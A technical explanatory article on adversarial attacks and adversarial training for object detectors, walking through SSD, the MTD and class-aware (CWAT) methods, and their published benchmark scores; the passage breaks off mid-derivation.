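# Class-aware adversarial training for object detection, and robustness methods beyond image classification

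## Object detectors, adversarial examples and adversarial training

Adversarial training is a method of making a neural network harder to fool by training it on inputs that an attack has altered to make it fail, together with the correct answers. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. An object detector returns a box, a class label such as "car" or "person", and a confidence score for every object in an image. Driver-assistance and video surveillance systems depend on detectors, and changes to an image that a person would hardly notice can make a detector miss nearly everything in it. Class-aware adversarial training, which dates from 2021, is one of several attempts to adapt the method to detectors. It gives every class of object equal weight in the attack.

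### How a one-stage detector works

The Single Shot MultiBox Detector (SSD) is an old design, but robustness studies still often test it, as Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) point out in *LipSSD*. It is a one-stage detector, meaning that one network produces all the boxes and labels in a single pass. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that might hold an object and then classify each region.

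*SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) builds its detector on a backbone, the part of the network that turns pixels into features. The backbone is VGG-16, first trained to classify photographs from the large ImageNet collection, with its classification layers removed. SSD adds further layers after the backbone, each dividing the image into a coarser grid than the one before, until the grid has a single cell.

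Each grid cell has four or six default boxes, which are template rectangles of fixed size and shape centred on that cell. An image of 300 by 300 pixels has 8,732 of them. For each default box, the network produces a score for every class, including "background", and four offsets that shift the box's centre and adjust its width and height. Pascal VOC, a standard test collection, has 20 object classes, so the network produces 25 numbers per box and 218,300 per image.

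Training requires a rule for matching default boxes to objects. The rule uses intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two square boxes are 100 pixels on a side and one is 20 pixels to the right of the other, they share 8,000 square pixels and together cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. At a shift of 40 pixels, it drops to 0.43. SSD matches each real object to the default box with the highest IoU, and also to any other default box whose IoU with the object exceeds 0.5. The correct label for all remaining boxes is "background".

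The network then learns by reducing a loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. SSD's loss has two parts:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\left(L_{\text{cls}} + L_{\text{box}}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of matched default boxes. The labelling loss $L_{\text{cls}}$ is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The box-position loss $L_{\text{box}}$ grows with the distance between the predicted offsets and the correct ones, and counts only matched boxes. Nearly all of the 8,732 boxes are unmatched, so Liu and colleagues kept only the unmatched boxes with the highest labelling loss, at most three for every matched box.

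A trained SSD usually puts several boxes on the same object. The last step, non-maximum suppression, removes the duplicates. It discards boxes with a confidence below 0.01, then takes the most confident box of a class and deletes every other box of that class whose IoU with it exceeds 0.45. It repeats this with the next most confident remaining box, and keeps at most 200 boxes per image. The training loss is computed without this step.

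### Scoring a detector

A detection counts as correct if its label is right and its box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with a real object that no other detection has already claimed. (Some benchmarks also use stricter thresholds.) Average precision, or AP, combines these verdicts into one score per class. Suppose a test set contains four cars and a detector returns five "car" boxes, here in order of confidence:

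| Confidence | Correct? | Share of boxes correct so far (precision) | Cars found so far (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.70 | no | 2/3 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.60 | yes | 3/4 | 3 of 4 |
| 0.30 | no | 3/5 | 3 of 4 |

AP is the area under the precision-recall curve. In this example, it equals the precision at the point where the detector finds each car, averaged over all four cars, with zero for the car it missed. That gives (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69, which papers usually report as 69. AP depends on how the boxes are ranked by confidence. If the false box had a confidence of 0.99 instead of 0.70, AP would be lower, even though the same boxes would be correct.

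Mean average precision (mAP) is the unweighted mean of average precision (AP) over the classes. A detector with an AP of 69 on cars and 41 on bicycles has an mAP of 55, even if the test set has ten cars for every bicycle. On the 4,952 test images of Pascal VOC 2007, the original SSD scored 74.3 mAP at 59 images a second, and Faster R-CNN scored 73.2 at 7.

### Adversarial examples and how to find them

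An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. The best-known example appears in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), and the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints it. In it, a classifier labels a photograph "panda", then labels it "gibbon" after a change too faint to notice.

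Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the large number of inputs a network receives, because many small changes can add up to a large one. A colour image of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000 values. If a unit in the network adds them all up, each multiplied by a weight of average size 0.001, random noise mostly cancels out in the sum. But an attacker who moves every value by 3% of its range, up or down according to the sign of its weight, shifts the total by about 8.

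To find the right direction for each pixel, an attacker can use the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The gradient gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change raises the loss, and one backward pass through the network computes it for all of them at once. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step that way:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

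In this formula $x$ is the image, $y$ the correct answer, $\theta$ the network's weights and $L$ the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, plus or minus, so every pixel value moves by exactly $\epsilon$. This is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value. Work on detectors usually uses a budget of 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Some papers instead limit the total size of the change (the ℓ2 norm), so their budgets are not comparable with these.

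A threat model specifies the attacker's budget, which is what the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows. The common assumption is a white-box attacker, who has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. This pessimistic assumption is useful because a defence that holds against a well-informed attacker should also hold against a less-informed one.

FGSM has an obvious weakness. The gradient is only accurate near the starting image, and one long step may overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

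$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi$ projects any pixel value outside the budget back to the budget's edge. With a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, a pixel value needs at least four steps to reach the edge from its original value, and it can change direction along the way. With a step size of 8, it mostly jumps between extremes. The choice of step size later changed the published scores of several robust detectors.

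Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, showed how much the choice of attack matters. They tested one defended classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes, at a budget of 8. The classifier labelled 56.1% of images correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Any measured robust accuracy, the share of images a model still gets right under attack, is therefore an upper limit that a better attack may lower.

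### Training on adversarial examples

Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a handwritten-digit classifier on an even mix of clean images and FGSM examples, generating new FGSM examples as the weights changed. Its error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Adding random noise of the same size during training barely helped, leaving the error rate at 86% or above.

Resistance to FGSM turned out to be a low bar. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large budget had no resistance to PGD at all. They proposed training on PGD examples instead, and wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

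$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

In this formula, $\delta$ is the change to the image, and $S$ is the set of all changes within the budget. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change that makes the loss $L$ as high as possible. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images $x$ and correct answers $y$ from the data $\mathcal{D}$. The outer minimum is the defender's problem of choosing weights $\theta$ that keep this worst-case loss low on average. In practice, training alternates between the two problems. PGD alters a small batch of images, one training step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that batch, and the cycle repeats with new images and the updated weights.

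If the inner problem could be solved exactly, a low loss would guarantee that no allowed change could fool the model on those images, but PGD only approximates the solution. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from as many as 100,000 random points around a single image and found that the final losses were close together. They took this as evidence that gradient-based attacks would not do much better, and it is good evidence, though not a proof.

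The defence lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% with normal training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Adversarial training is also slower. PGD with $K$ steps needs $K$ extra passes through the network for each weight update, so 7-step training takes roughly eight times the computation of normal training.

Free adversarial training removes most of the extra computation needed to generate attacks. A backward pass that computes the gradient for the weights can also compute the gradient for the image with little extra computation. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses both gradients to update the model and the attack in the same pass. Because each pass gives only one attack step, the method repeats every batch $m$ times in a row and divides the number of runs through the data by $m$. Each new batch starts from the perturbation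 that the last one ended with. On CIFAR-10, with $m = 8$, training took 785 minutes, compared with 5,418 for 7-step PGD training. Accuracy under a 20-step attack was 46.8%, compared with 45.8% for PGD training, and accuracy on clean images was 86.0%, compared with 87.3%.

Free adversarial training is called "free" because it takes about as long as ordinary training on the same long schedule. *Fast is better than free* (2020) points out that the method still needed more than ten hours to train a CIFAR-10 classifier, while ordinary training can finish in minutes. Detectors are already slow to train, so the time saved over standard adversarial training matters a good deal, and later work on robust detectors adopted the method.

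Classifiers have improved since then. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Its best ImageNet model scores 78.8% on clean images and 62.1% under attack at a budget of 4, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). The newest entry on that leaderboard dates from 2024. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for a model with the same architecture, 79.7% and 62.3% on a sample of 1,000 images. So even at half the budget customary for detectors, one of the most robust public classifiers still misclassifies more than a third of images under attack. The 30 robust ImageNet models on the leaderboard also still trail ordinary models of matching architecture by an average of 8.5 percentage points on clean images.

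These scores mostly cover small changes to natural images. Reznik and colleagues generated images on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time on the images where it disagreed with another model, which is no better than chance. A person's choice matched the majority choice of other people at least 85% of the time.

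### Why detectors are harder to defend

Adversarial attacks can remove almost all of an undefended detector's accuracy. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023) tested a standard SSD on Pascal VOC against 20-step PGD with a budget of 8. Its class-averaged AP fell from 76.2 to 1.3 when the attack raised only the labelling loss (a classification attack), and to 5.3 when it raised only the box-position loss (a box attack).

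The min-max formula carries over unchanged to object detectors, with the detector's loss in place of the classifier's. But the detector's loss adds up errors in labels and box positions over many objects, so the defender has to decide which part of it the training attack should raise, a choice that doesn't arise with a classifier. Zhang and Wang (2019) stress in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* that labels and box positions come from separate outputs on a shared backbone, so a change aimed at one usually disturbs the other.

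A detector also returns a variable number of boxes, which may be two for one image and thirty for the next, whereas a classifier for 20 classes always returns 20 scores. An attack can change the number of boxes. If it raises the confidence of a badly placed box above that of a good one, and the two overlap enough, non-maximum suppression deletes the good box and the detector loses an object it had found.

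Lébé and colleagues use three names, which they credit to earlier work by Chow and colleagues, for the resulting failures. In a vanishing attack, real objects disappear from the output, for instance because their scores fall below the confidence threshold. A fabrication attack produces boxes where there is no object, and can use any of the thousands of default boxes that should be classified as background. A mislabelling attack leaves the box in place but changes its class, which lowers the score twice because the detector misses an object of one class and reports a false one of another. Missing a real pedestrian and detecting a nonexistent one are very different problems for a vehicle, but both lower mAP, and a single mAP figure does not show which occurred. Other attacks aim to slow the detector down.

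## Training against labelling and box errors: the 2019 multi-task method

Zhang and Wang attacked the labelling loss and the box loss separately, then trained the detector on whichever altered image did more damage. They named the method MTD, for "multi-task domain", after these two tasks. It was the standard baseline for new defences for about two years. Li and colleagues later re-tested it with smaller attack steps and found no significant gain over plain adversarial training. The results below are therefore mainly of historical interest, but later methods reused several of the ideas.

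### Two earlier attacks: DAG and RAP

By 2019 researchers had published many attacks on detectors and hardly any defences. Zhang and Wang compared eight of the attacks. All eight manipulate the labelling loss, and three also manipulate the box-position loss. Zhang and Wang used two of the eight, DAG and RAP, to test their defence against attacks not used in training.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, introduced DAG (Dense Adversary Generation) to attack Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector. DAG assigns a wrong label to every proposal (a region that the first stage passes on for classification). Each step changes the image to lower the scores of the correct labels and raise those of the assigned wrong ones. It ignores proposals that the detector already mislabels, and the attack stops once every proposal is mislabelled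 or after 150 steps.

Attacking a detector is difficult partly because it proposes new regions on the altered image and may label them correctly. Xie and colleagues therefore attacked about 3,000 overlapping proposals per image instead of the usual 300. One Faster R-CNN fell from 72.1 mAP to 3.4. When they randomly scrambled the same perturbations before adding them, the detector still scored 72.0, so the drop came from the pattern of the perturbations, not their size.

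RAP (robust adversarial perturbation) targets the proposal stage. *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2018) combines two terms. The first lowers the confidence of good proposals, and the second pushes their predicted offsets towards the extreme value of 100,000, so that any proposal that survives has the wrong position or size. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 object classes, RAP lowered a Faster R-CNN's mAP from 59.2 to 5.1, while random noise lowered it by half a point.

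### Two tasks, two gradients

Zhang and Wang first tested whether an attack on one task also harms the other. In a standard detector, they measured how often the label was right and how well the predicted box fitted the object, before and after a one-step attack with a budget of 8. They included only default boxes that overlapped a real object with an IoU above 0.5. Attacking either classification or box prediction made both the labels and the boxes worse. They took these measurements before non-maximum suppression, so the damage must have spread through the layers that the two tasks share. In normal use, non-maximum suppression is a second way for an attack on one task to harm the other.

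Zhang and Wang then compared the gradients of the two losses with respect to the image. The gradients differed in size, and for many pixel values they pointed in different directions. They also attacked a single image many times from random starting points and plotted the resulting images on a plane. Those from classification attacks and those from box attacks formed two partly overlapping clouds. Zhang and Wang called this problem misaligned task gradients.

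An example with made-up numbers shows why misalignment might matter. Suppose raising one pixel value by one unit raises the labelling loss by 0.5 and lowers the box-position loss by 0.4. The summed loss rises by 0.1, so an FGSM attack on the sum raises the pixel value by the full budget. At another pixel value, the effects are +0.1 and −0.4, so the attack lowers it, which raises the box-position loss but lowers the labelling loss. The resulting image raises neither loss as much as an attack on that loss alone could.

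### The training algorithm

MTD avoids the compromise by making two altered versions of each training image. Both start from the same point $\tilde{x}$, which is the original image plus random noise within the budget, and both take one FGSM step:

$$\bar{x}_{\text{cls}} = \Pi\left(\tilde{x} + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L_{\text{cls}}(\tilde{x})\right)\right)$$

$$\bar{x}_{\text{box}} = \Pi\left(\tilde{x} + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L_{\text{box}}(\tilde{x})\right)\right)$$

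With a budget of 8, a pixel value that starts 3 below its original level and moves up by 8 ends 5 above it. One that starts 3 above would end 11 above, so the projection $\Pi$ pulls it back to 8. The algorithm then computes the total loss, $L_{\text{cls}} + L_{\text{box}}$, for both versions of the image, keeps the one with the higher loss, and updates the weights with one training step on it. Zhang and Wang make this choice once per image. Li and colleagues later described it as a separate choice for every object, which is a slightly different method.

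This reasoning is incomplete because, for small changes, a step along the sign of the summed gradient raises the total loss more than any other step within the budget. MTD also chooses from a smaller set of images than plain adversarial training does, so it could never find a higher total loss if both maximisation problems were solved exactly. If MTD has an advantage, it must be that a detector learns more from images aimed at one task, which can only be tested by experiment. Chen, Kung and Chen (2021), in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, raised the opposite concern, that an image aimed at one task may not attack the other effectively.

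### What MTD scored

Zhang and Wang trained five versions of SSD on Pascal VOC and attacked each with a budget of 8. The scores are mAP:

| Training | Clean images | Classification attack | Box attack | DAG | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.6 |
| Adversarial, summed loss (plain) | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 40.8 |
| Adversarial, labelling loss only | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 | 43.4 |
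| Adversarial, box-position loss only | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 43.6 |
| MTD | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 | 44.9 |

MTD beat plain adversarial training in every test, by 9.3 points on clean images and 10.8 under the classification attack. It clearly beat training on a single loss only under the classification attack, by 5.4 points. Under DAG and RAP, it led the best single-loss version by about a point or less, and under the box attack it came slightly behind the detector trained on the labelling loss alone.

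Chen, Kung and Chen tried to reproduce that figure but found no official code and no stated number of attack steps, so they wrote their own version of the method using free adversarial training. It scored 46.6 on clean images, close to the original, but only 22.1 under a 10-step classification attack, compared with the published 29.1.

MTD also lost 24 points on clean images, far more than classifiers usually lose. Dong, Wei and Lin (2022), in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, put the drop at nearly 30 points, but they compared MTD's 48.0 with a stronger standard SSD that scored 77.5. They attribute the drop to a conflict between learning from clean images and learning from adversarial ones, since both change the same weights. When they trained an MTD detector a little further on a batch of clean images, its loss rose on most adversarial images. The effect was stronger in the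 other direction, when training on adversarial images raised the loss on clean ones.

The method also worked on other detector designs. Zhang and Wang applied it to SSD with two other backbones and to three other one-stage detectors, including YOLOv3. The defended detectors scored between 22.9 and 29.4 under DAG and between 39.1 and 48.7 under RAP, while the undefended ones all scored below 1 under DAG and below 9 under RAP. Zhang and Wang also tested attacks computed on a different detector, which an attacker without access to the weights might use. These did no measurable harm to the defended SSD, which scored about 49 on the attacked images and 48.0 on clean ones.

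On COCO, a standard SSD's score fell from 39.8 to 2.8 under 20 steps of RAP, while the MTD version's fell from 27.8 to 16.5. With a different backbone, DarkNet-53, the scores were 20.9 on clean images and 18.8 under attack. RAP is the only attack for which Zhang and Wang give COCO results, and it was the weakest of their four attacks on Pascal VOC, so the COCO scores probably overstate the defence's robustness.

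Small objects remained a common cause of failure, as they are for ordinary one-stage detectors. The defended detector also had trouble with objects that look like another class, and gave them low confidence. In other images it got the box, the label or both wrong. Zhang and Wang expected better detector designs to help with small objects and better classifiers to help with look-alikes. Adversarial training can also be combined with changes to the network itself. Lébé and colleagues gained up to 15 points on unseen attacks by limiting how sharply the output of an adversarially trained SSD can change with its input.

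### Adding YOLO's objectness score

Some detectors have more than two losses to attack. YOLOv4, a fast one-stage detector, gives every box an objectness score, its confidence that the box contains an object of any kind, and has a third loss for errors in this score. Choi and Tian (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, attacked each loss separately on KITTI, a set of street scenes labelled with cars, cyclists and pedestrians.

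The detector scored 80.1 mAP on clean images. A 10-step PGD attack with a perturbation budget of 8 lowered the score by 9.6 points when it targeted the labelling loss and by 10.7 when it targeted the box-position loss. Targeting the objectness loss lowered it by 55.8 points, slightly more than targeting all three losses together, and filled the images with boxes that contained no objects.

The classification attack is surprisingly weak against YOLOv4, given that the same kind of attack removes nearly all of SSD's accuracy. This is probably because the two detectors handle background differently. SSD treats "background" as one of the classes, so its labelling loss covers thousands of empty boxes. YOLOv4's labelling loss counts only boxes that contain a real object and leaves the empty ones to the objectness loss. An attack that ignores objectness can therefore do little to create false detections.

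Choi and Tian extended MTD to match. Their method makes three altered images, one per loss, keeps the one with the highest total loss, and trains on it together with the clean image. They tested it on KITTI and on a subset of COCO with eight traffic-related classes, such as trucks and stop signs. These are the mAP scores under a 10-step objectness attack with a budget of 4:

| Training | KITTI | COCO traffic classes |
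|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.4 | 22.2 |
| Summed loss (plain) | 39.7 | 34.6 |
| MTD | 36.1 | 33.3 |
| Labelling loss only | 39.3 | 31.7 |
| Box-position loss only | 37.9 | 33.2 |
| Objectness loss only | 49.4 | 33.3 |
| Strongest of three | 42.3 | 34.8 |

Objectness matters on KITTI, where training on the objectness loss alone beat every other version by at least 7 points. On the COCO subset, the adversarially trained versions all scored within about 3 points of each other, and the full method beat plain adversarial training by only 0.2 points.

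Choi and Tian attribute the difference to misaligned gradients. In an example image from KITTI, the classification attacks and box attacks formed separate clusters, with the objectness attacks between them. They suggest that misalignment is worse on KITTI, so a defence works better there if it ignores the classification and box tasks. But if misaligned gradients weaken attacks on the summed loss, plain adversarial training should have done especially badly on KITTI. Instead, it beat MTD by 3.5 points there and by 1.3 on the COCO subset. The test is somewhat unfair to MTD, which never trained on the objectness loss, but the results are still hard to reconcile with Zhang and Wang's argument against attacking the summed loss.

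### Adversarial examples for ordinary accuracy

In *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021) used adversarial examples as extra training data to improve a detector's performance on ordinary images, a different aim from MTD's. Their method, Det-AdvProp, borrows MTD's selection rule. It makes the same two altered images and keeps the one with the higher total loss. Its usual budget is 1, an eighth of Zhang and Wang's.

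Each training step uses both the clean image and its adversarial version, but sends them through separate batch normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers inside a network using their average and spread. Clean and adversarial images produce different averages and spreads, so shared values would fit neither well. The layers for adversarial images are no longer needed after training, so the finished detector is exactly as large and fast as an ordinary one.

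Chen, Xie and colleagues tested Det-AdvProp on COCO with six sizes of EfficientDet, then among the best detectors. They used COCO's main score, which also averages over stricter IoU thresholds and is therefore lower than mAP at 0.5. The method raised this score by 0.3 to 0.8 points, with the largest gain, from 46.8 to 47.6, on the mid-sized D3. Adding AutoAugment, a set of automatically chosen image transformations, increased the gain to as much as 1.1 points. Det-AdvProp takes about three times as much computation as normal training, but training D3 normally for three times as long raised its score only to 47.0.

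The smallest gains deserve some caution, because the researchers chose the attack for the three smallest models using clean accuracy, the same measure they then reported. An attack that simply raised the loss had made these models slightly worse, so the researchers switched to a gentler one that pushes the detector towards randomly chosen labels.

Det-AdvProp's gains were larger on images damaged by ordinary causes such as noise, snow or heavy compression. It added 0.8 to 2.7 points on a version of COCO with 15 such kinds of damage. This is robustness to bad conditions rather than to an attacker.

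Chen, Xie and colleagues compared the selection rule with an attack on the summed loss, this time keeping everything else in Det-AdvProp the same. For the three largest models, attacking the sum raised the score on clean images by 0.3 points, while choosing between the two altered images raised it by 0.5 to 0.8. This supports Zhang and Wang's rule, at least for tiny perturbations and accuracy on clean images. Zhang and Wang's own training method, at the same budget of 1, lowered D3's clean score from 46.8 to 45.3. It trains only on the altered images and has no separate normalisation layers.

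## How class-aware adversarial training works

MTD avoids attacking the summed loss by choosing between two single-task attacks. Chen, Kung and Chen's method, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2021, keeps the sum but changes how much each part can contribute to it. The simplest of its three versions caps the loss of each task, so that neither labels nor box positions dominate the attack. Object-wise adversarial training (OWAT) caps the loss of each object separately. Class-wise adversarial training (CWAT), the full method, also gives every class in the image equal weight.

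### How one object or class can dominate an attack

SSD's loss adds up the errors of all matched default boxes, so an attack can raise the total without raising every term. Chen, Kung and Chen describe two ways this leaves some objects unaffected.

A single object can dominate the total loss because its own loss has no upper limit. The labelling loss of a box is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. It is 0.7 at a probability of 50%, 4.6 at 1% and 13.8 at one in a million. An attack can therefore keep raising the total by lowering this probability for one object that is already badly mislabelled, while the detector still finds the objects around it.

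A class with many objects in an image can dominate the summed loss. If an image shows ten people and one bus, and each matches the same number of default boxes, the people supply ten of every eleven terms in the sum. An attack on the sum will usually make the people harder to detect, even when this makes the bus easier to detect.

If the attack leaves the bus easy to detect, adversarial training on that image does little to make the detector robust on buses.

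Chen, Kung and Chen illustrate this with an image on which they attacked the summed loss of an ordinary SSD. The detector still found some of the objects after 20 PGD steps with a budget of 16, twice the usual one. One image cannot show how common the problem is, but similar difficulties arise in research on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model during training. *AnywhereDoor* (2025) notes that detection datasets contain far more people than buses, and that people and chairs often appear together in Pascal VOC. Its method of planting backdoors therefore selects training images by class instead of at random. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) needs altered images that fool a detector about one chosen object. Raising the full detection loss works poorly for this, partly because other objects and the background interfere,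 so the method averages the labelling loss over only the predictions that match the chosen object.

### Universal perturbations

The idea of capping the loss comes from research on universal perturbations. Each is a single fixed pattern that makes a classifier mislabel most of the images it is added to. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found such patterns for six ImageNet classifiers. With a budget of 10, the patterns changed the predicted label of 78% to 94% of new images. The algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time and skips those where the current pattern already fools the classifier. For each of the others, it finds the smallest extra change that alters the label, adds this to the pattern and projects the result back into the budget.

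Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, used gradient steps on the average loss over all $N$ images instead:

$$\max_{\delta \in S}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min\left(\ell(x_i+\delta,\, y_i),\; \beta\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one image and $\beta$ is a cap on that loss. Without the cap, a pattern could make the average loss arbitrarily large by fooling a single image. On the ImageNet classifier Inception-V3, the attack fooled more images with a cap of 9 than with none.

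Chen, Kung and Chen applied the same reasoning to the objects within one image. An attack on a detector has to fool it about many objects, much as a universal perturbation has to fool a classifier on many images. Both attacks maximise a sum of many losses, and a single term can dominate the sum. The analogy is loose, because a universal perturbation must also work on images the attacker has never seen, whereas an attack on a detector is computed for one known image and can change the pixels around each object differently.

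Universal perturbations also affect some classes more than others. In *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (2021), a single perturbation lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on every class except birds. Making a separate perturbation for each class lowered accuracy sharply on all ten. This method can't be applied directly to detectors, because one image can contain objects of several classes. CWAT instead changes the weight of each class in the loss.

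### Capping the loss of each task and object

The task-wise version caps the two parts of the detector's loss before adding them:

$$L_{\text{task}} = \min\left(L_{\text{cls}},\, \beta\right) + \min\left(L_{\text{box}},\, \beta\right)$$

A loss above the cap counts as exactly $\beta$. A small change to the image no longer affects it, so its gradient is zero:

$$\nabla_x \min(\ell, \beta) = \begin{cases} \nabla_x \ell & \text{if } \ell < \beta \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \beta \end{cases}$$

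Once a loss reaches the cap, its gradient is zero, so only the remaining losses determine the attack's next step. If a later step brings the loss back below the cap, it contributes to the gradient again.

Capping the loss for a whole task is crude because SSD's labelling loss covers all objects in the image, so one badly mislabelled object can push it above the cap. The attack then stops targeting labels, even for objects that the detector still labels correctly.

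OWAT avoids this by capping the losses of each matched default box $j$ separately:

$$L_{\text{object}} = \sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\min\left(\ell^{\text{cls}}_j,\, \beta\right) + \min\left(\ell^{\text{box}}_j,\, \beta\right)\right]$$

When a box's loss reaches its cap, that loss stops contributing to the gradient, without affecting the other boxes. The labelling loss and box-position loss have separate caps, so the attack can keep displacing a box after its labelling loss has reached the cap.

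Chen, Kung and Chen set $\beta$ to 6 for both tasks. They chose this value by training task-wise detectors with different caps on Pascal VOC and attacking them with 10-step PGD at a budget of 8. These are some of the mAP scores:

| Cap | Clean images | Classification attack | Box attack | Class-wise attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 17.3 | 31.0 | 16.5 |
| 2 | 53.5 | 19.1 | 29.7 | 13.2 |
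| 4 | 47.7 | 19.0 | 32.7 | 18.3 |
| 6 | 43.0 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 19.7 |
| 8 | 34.3 | 20.4 | 33.1 | 18.9 |
| 2 for labels, 6 for boxes | 52.9 | 22.6 | 30.2 | 14.6 |

A cap of 6 raised the scores under attack by 2.4 to 4.5 points compared with no cap, but lowered the score on clean images by 3.9 points. With a cap of 2 for labels and 6 for boxes, the detector scored 9.9 points higher on clean images than with the cap of 6 and slightly higher under the classification attack, but 5.1 points lower under the class-wise attack.

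The scores supporting this value come from the same test images as the main results, so the choice may slightly inflate those results. Chen, Kung and Chen also reused the value in OWAT and CWAT, where it caps the loss of a single box instead of a whole image, and a cap that works well for one may not work well for the other.

### Equal weight for every class

OWAT still lets a numerous class dominate. If an image has eight matched boxes for people and two for dogs, the people contribute four times as many terms. CWAT first averages the capped losses within each class and then averages over the classes:

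$$L_{\text{class}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{j \in c}\left[\min\left(\ell^{\text{cls}}_j,\, \beta\right) + \min\left(\ell^{\text{box}}_j,\, \beta\right)\right]$$

$C$ is the number of classes in the image and $n_c$ is the number of matched boxes in class $c$. An attack that maximises this loss is a class-wise attack. Li and colleagues describe the loss more simply, as the ordinary sum with a weight on each box, though their formula leaves out the caps. The weight of a box is $1/(C\,n_c)$, so in the example each person box has a weight of 1/16 and each dog box 1/4.

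In an image with only one class, all boxes have the same weight, so the weight changes the size of the gradient but not its direction. A sign step doesn't depend on the gradient's size, so the class-wise attack is identical to the object-wise one. CWAT can therefore differ from OWAT only on images with at least two classes.

The balancing also happens separately in each image, so a class gets no extra weight for being rare in the whole dataset. If buses appear in 1% of the training images, the class-wise attack targets them only in that 1%. The usual score, mAP, gives classes equal weight over the entire test set, so CWAT's loss matches it only partly.

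CWAT balances classes but not the individual objects within them, because its formulas treat each matched default box as an object. The *Supplemental Materials for Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* confirm that the attack uses every matched box, not just the best match for each real object. If nine boxes match one dog and one box matches another, the dog class gets the same weight as any other class, but the first dog gets 90% of that weight.

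According to the supplement, the attack loss also includes some unmatched background boxes. The class-wise formula has no term for background, so it is unclear how much weight these boxes get.

### A worked example

An invented image with eight person boxes and two dog boxes shows the effect of each change. For simplicity, the example uses only the labelling loss. Seven of the person boxes have a loss of 1, which means the network gives the correct class a probability of 37%. The eighth has a loss of 30, which means a probability near zero. Each dog box has a loss of 2, which means a probability of 14%.

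The plain sum of the losses is 7 + 30 + 4 = 41. The one very wrong person box contributes 30, or 73%, and the dogs contribute 10%. A cap of 6 reduces the sum to 7 + 6 + 4 = 17 and raises the dogs' share to 24%. Averaging within each class as well gives an average loss of 13/8, or 1.625, for people and 2 for dogs, which raises the dogs' share to 2/3.625, or 55%.

| Loss used in the attack | Very wrong person box | Other seven person boxes | Two dog boxes |
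|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 73% | 17% | 10% |
| Cap of 6 | 35% | 41% | 24% |
| Class averaging without a cap | 57% | 13% | 30% |
| Cap of 6 and class averaging | 21% | 24% | 55% |

Although each class has equal weight, the dogs account for more than half of the final loss because their average loss is slightly higher than the people's.

### Why the gradient matters more than the loss

These shares exaggerate the power of the very wrong box. An attack follows the gradient, and a large loss does not necessarily have a large gradient. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, work this out for models that label every pixel, and the same mathematics applies to a detector's boxes. Let $u_k$ be the network's raw score for class $k$, $p_k$ the probability that it computes from the scores, and $y$ the correct class.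 The derivatives of the labelling loss are:

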